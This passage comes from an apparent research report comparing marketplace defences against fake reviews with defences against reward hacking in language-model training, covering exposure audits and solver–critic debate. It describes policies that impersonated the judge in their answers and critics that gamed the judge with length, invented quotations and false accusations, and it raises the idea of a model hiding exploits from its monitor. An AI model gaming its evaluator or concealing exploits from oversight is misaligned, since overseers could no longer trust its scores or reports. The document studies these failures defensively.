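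A developer can also audit before training begins. The exposure test by Lyu and colleagues required 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of what it writes in one run. They used four judges to derive a minimum exposure below which no exploit had spread. In eight of nine runs with three other judges, this threshold correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit the judge. Platforms can't run such a test because they can't get a random sample of the tricks their sellers are about to try. However, the test covers only exploits that someone has thought to look for.

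Auditing carries over better than the other platform defences, and AI developers can do more of it than platforms can. But an audit stops working once developers train against its results or keep choosing the version that scores best on it.

### Debate between models

In the debate method that Kenton and colleagues tested, one copy of a model solves a maths problem and another criticizes the solution. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training improves both roles, and neither the judge nor the model being trained has access to the answer key.

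Platforms have nothing quite like this. A business can reply to a review and a rival can report one, but neither earns more for being right.

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its answers. Debate, which adds a critic, largely prevented such tricks. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closes about 45% of the gap between training without the critic (72.6%) and training with an answer key (77.3%). Accuracy then stayed near that peak, which matters more than the higher peak to a developer who has no answer key to show when to stop training.

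The critic can exploit the judge as well. Without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run, which fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. They expect a critic to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although its replies also used capital letters and accusations. A critic that was not trained alongside the solver worked no better than no critic, which agrees with the results on retraining. Two simpler remedies, comparing pairs of solutions and requiring numbered steps, did worse than the ordinary judge.

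Debate also takes longer to train, since only half of each batch improves the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. They tested it on maths, where they could check who was right, but debate is most needed where nobody can check. The main uncertainty is whether it works on tasks without a definite answer, where a judge might find a persuasive critic harder to resist.

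### Differences that limit the transfer

Developers control the optimizer, so they can run audits before training, read every answer, stop a run, change the reward and repeatedly restart from the same policy. Platforms see only the reviews that sellers submit, and sellers who lose an account can open another and use what they have learned. A defence that works poorly on platforms may therefore still work in training.

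However, a policy in training can make far more attempts than a seller could afford. In each of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy wrote 76,800 answers. A seller would have to spend about $1.5 million to post that many fake reviews of a $25 product, at the $19.37 per review calculated earlier. A trick that a policy writes once in 10,000 answers would turn up about eight times in such a run. A frozen judge also doesn't change in response to those attempts. A defence that makes each attempt unlikely to succeed may therefore be enough against sellers but not against a policy.

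Platforms can detect sellers who buy fake reviews through the reviewers they share, but a single policy has no such network. It may still repeat an exploit across its answers, as happened with the impersonations, so comparing many answers can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in one. This works best after the exploit has spread, whereas shared reviewers can be visible while a seller's campaign is still running.

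Deterrence requires someone who can anticipate a penalty and decide not to cheat because of it. A fine can stop a seller who has never bought a fake review from buying one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty changes the policy only after the policy has produced an exploit and the monitor has detected it. A model that could reason about its own training might avoid exploits because it expects a penalty, but it might also learn to hide them from the monitor.

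### The case for and against the analogy

Wahi comes closest to arguing for the analogy, although that report is about AI agents and does not discuss fake reviews. Its central claim is that optimization moves towards an evaluator's errors rather than averaging them out. The same is true of a marketplace where sellers copy whatever raised a competitor's rating. The score rewards a trick whether the seller planned it or found it by accident.

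Economic theory supports this view, because the models of Frankel and Kartik and of Hardt and colleagues apply to anyone who can change the data behind a decision, not only to sellers. The experiments add some specific parallels: evaluators that forget old exploits become vulnerable to them again, blocking one tactic makes room for another, and a check helps most when its errors differ from the evaluator's.

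The best argument against the analogy is that reward models fail for a different reason. *CoRe* attributes the problem to missing supervision, since optimization moves the generator to unfamiliar outputs for which the reward model has had no labels. Gao and colleagues likewise explained their curves without assuming a strategic policy. Fake reviews, by contrast, are often dangerous because they look familiar. If this argument is right, developers should spend their money on labels for unfamiliar answers, and methods for catching fraudsters would be a distraction.

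Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working for longer than updating the reward model, because the critic becomes more capable along with the policy. No platform can turn a seller's skill at deception into an equally skilled inspector, so a developer who copied only platform defences would overlook debate.

Each explanation fits some of the evidence. The fluent wrong solutions in Wang's runs looked like ordinary answers, much as good fakes look like ordinary reviews, while the video generator moved toward outputs on which its reward model had no data. The analogy probably becomes more accurate as policies get better at reasoning about their judges. Running the exposure test on a far more capable policy would help show how much that matters. If the policy's first successful exploit was one that its starting version almost never wrote, and no series of smaller steps led to it, the policy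 would have behaved more like a seller than like the small policies in these experiments.
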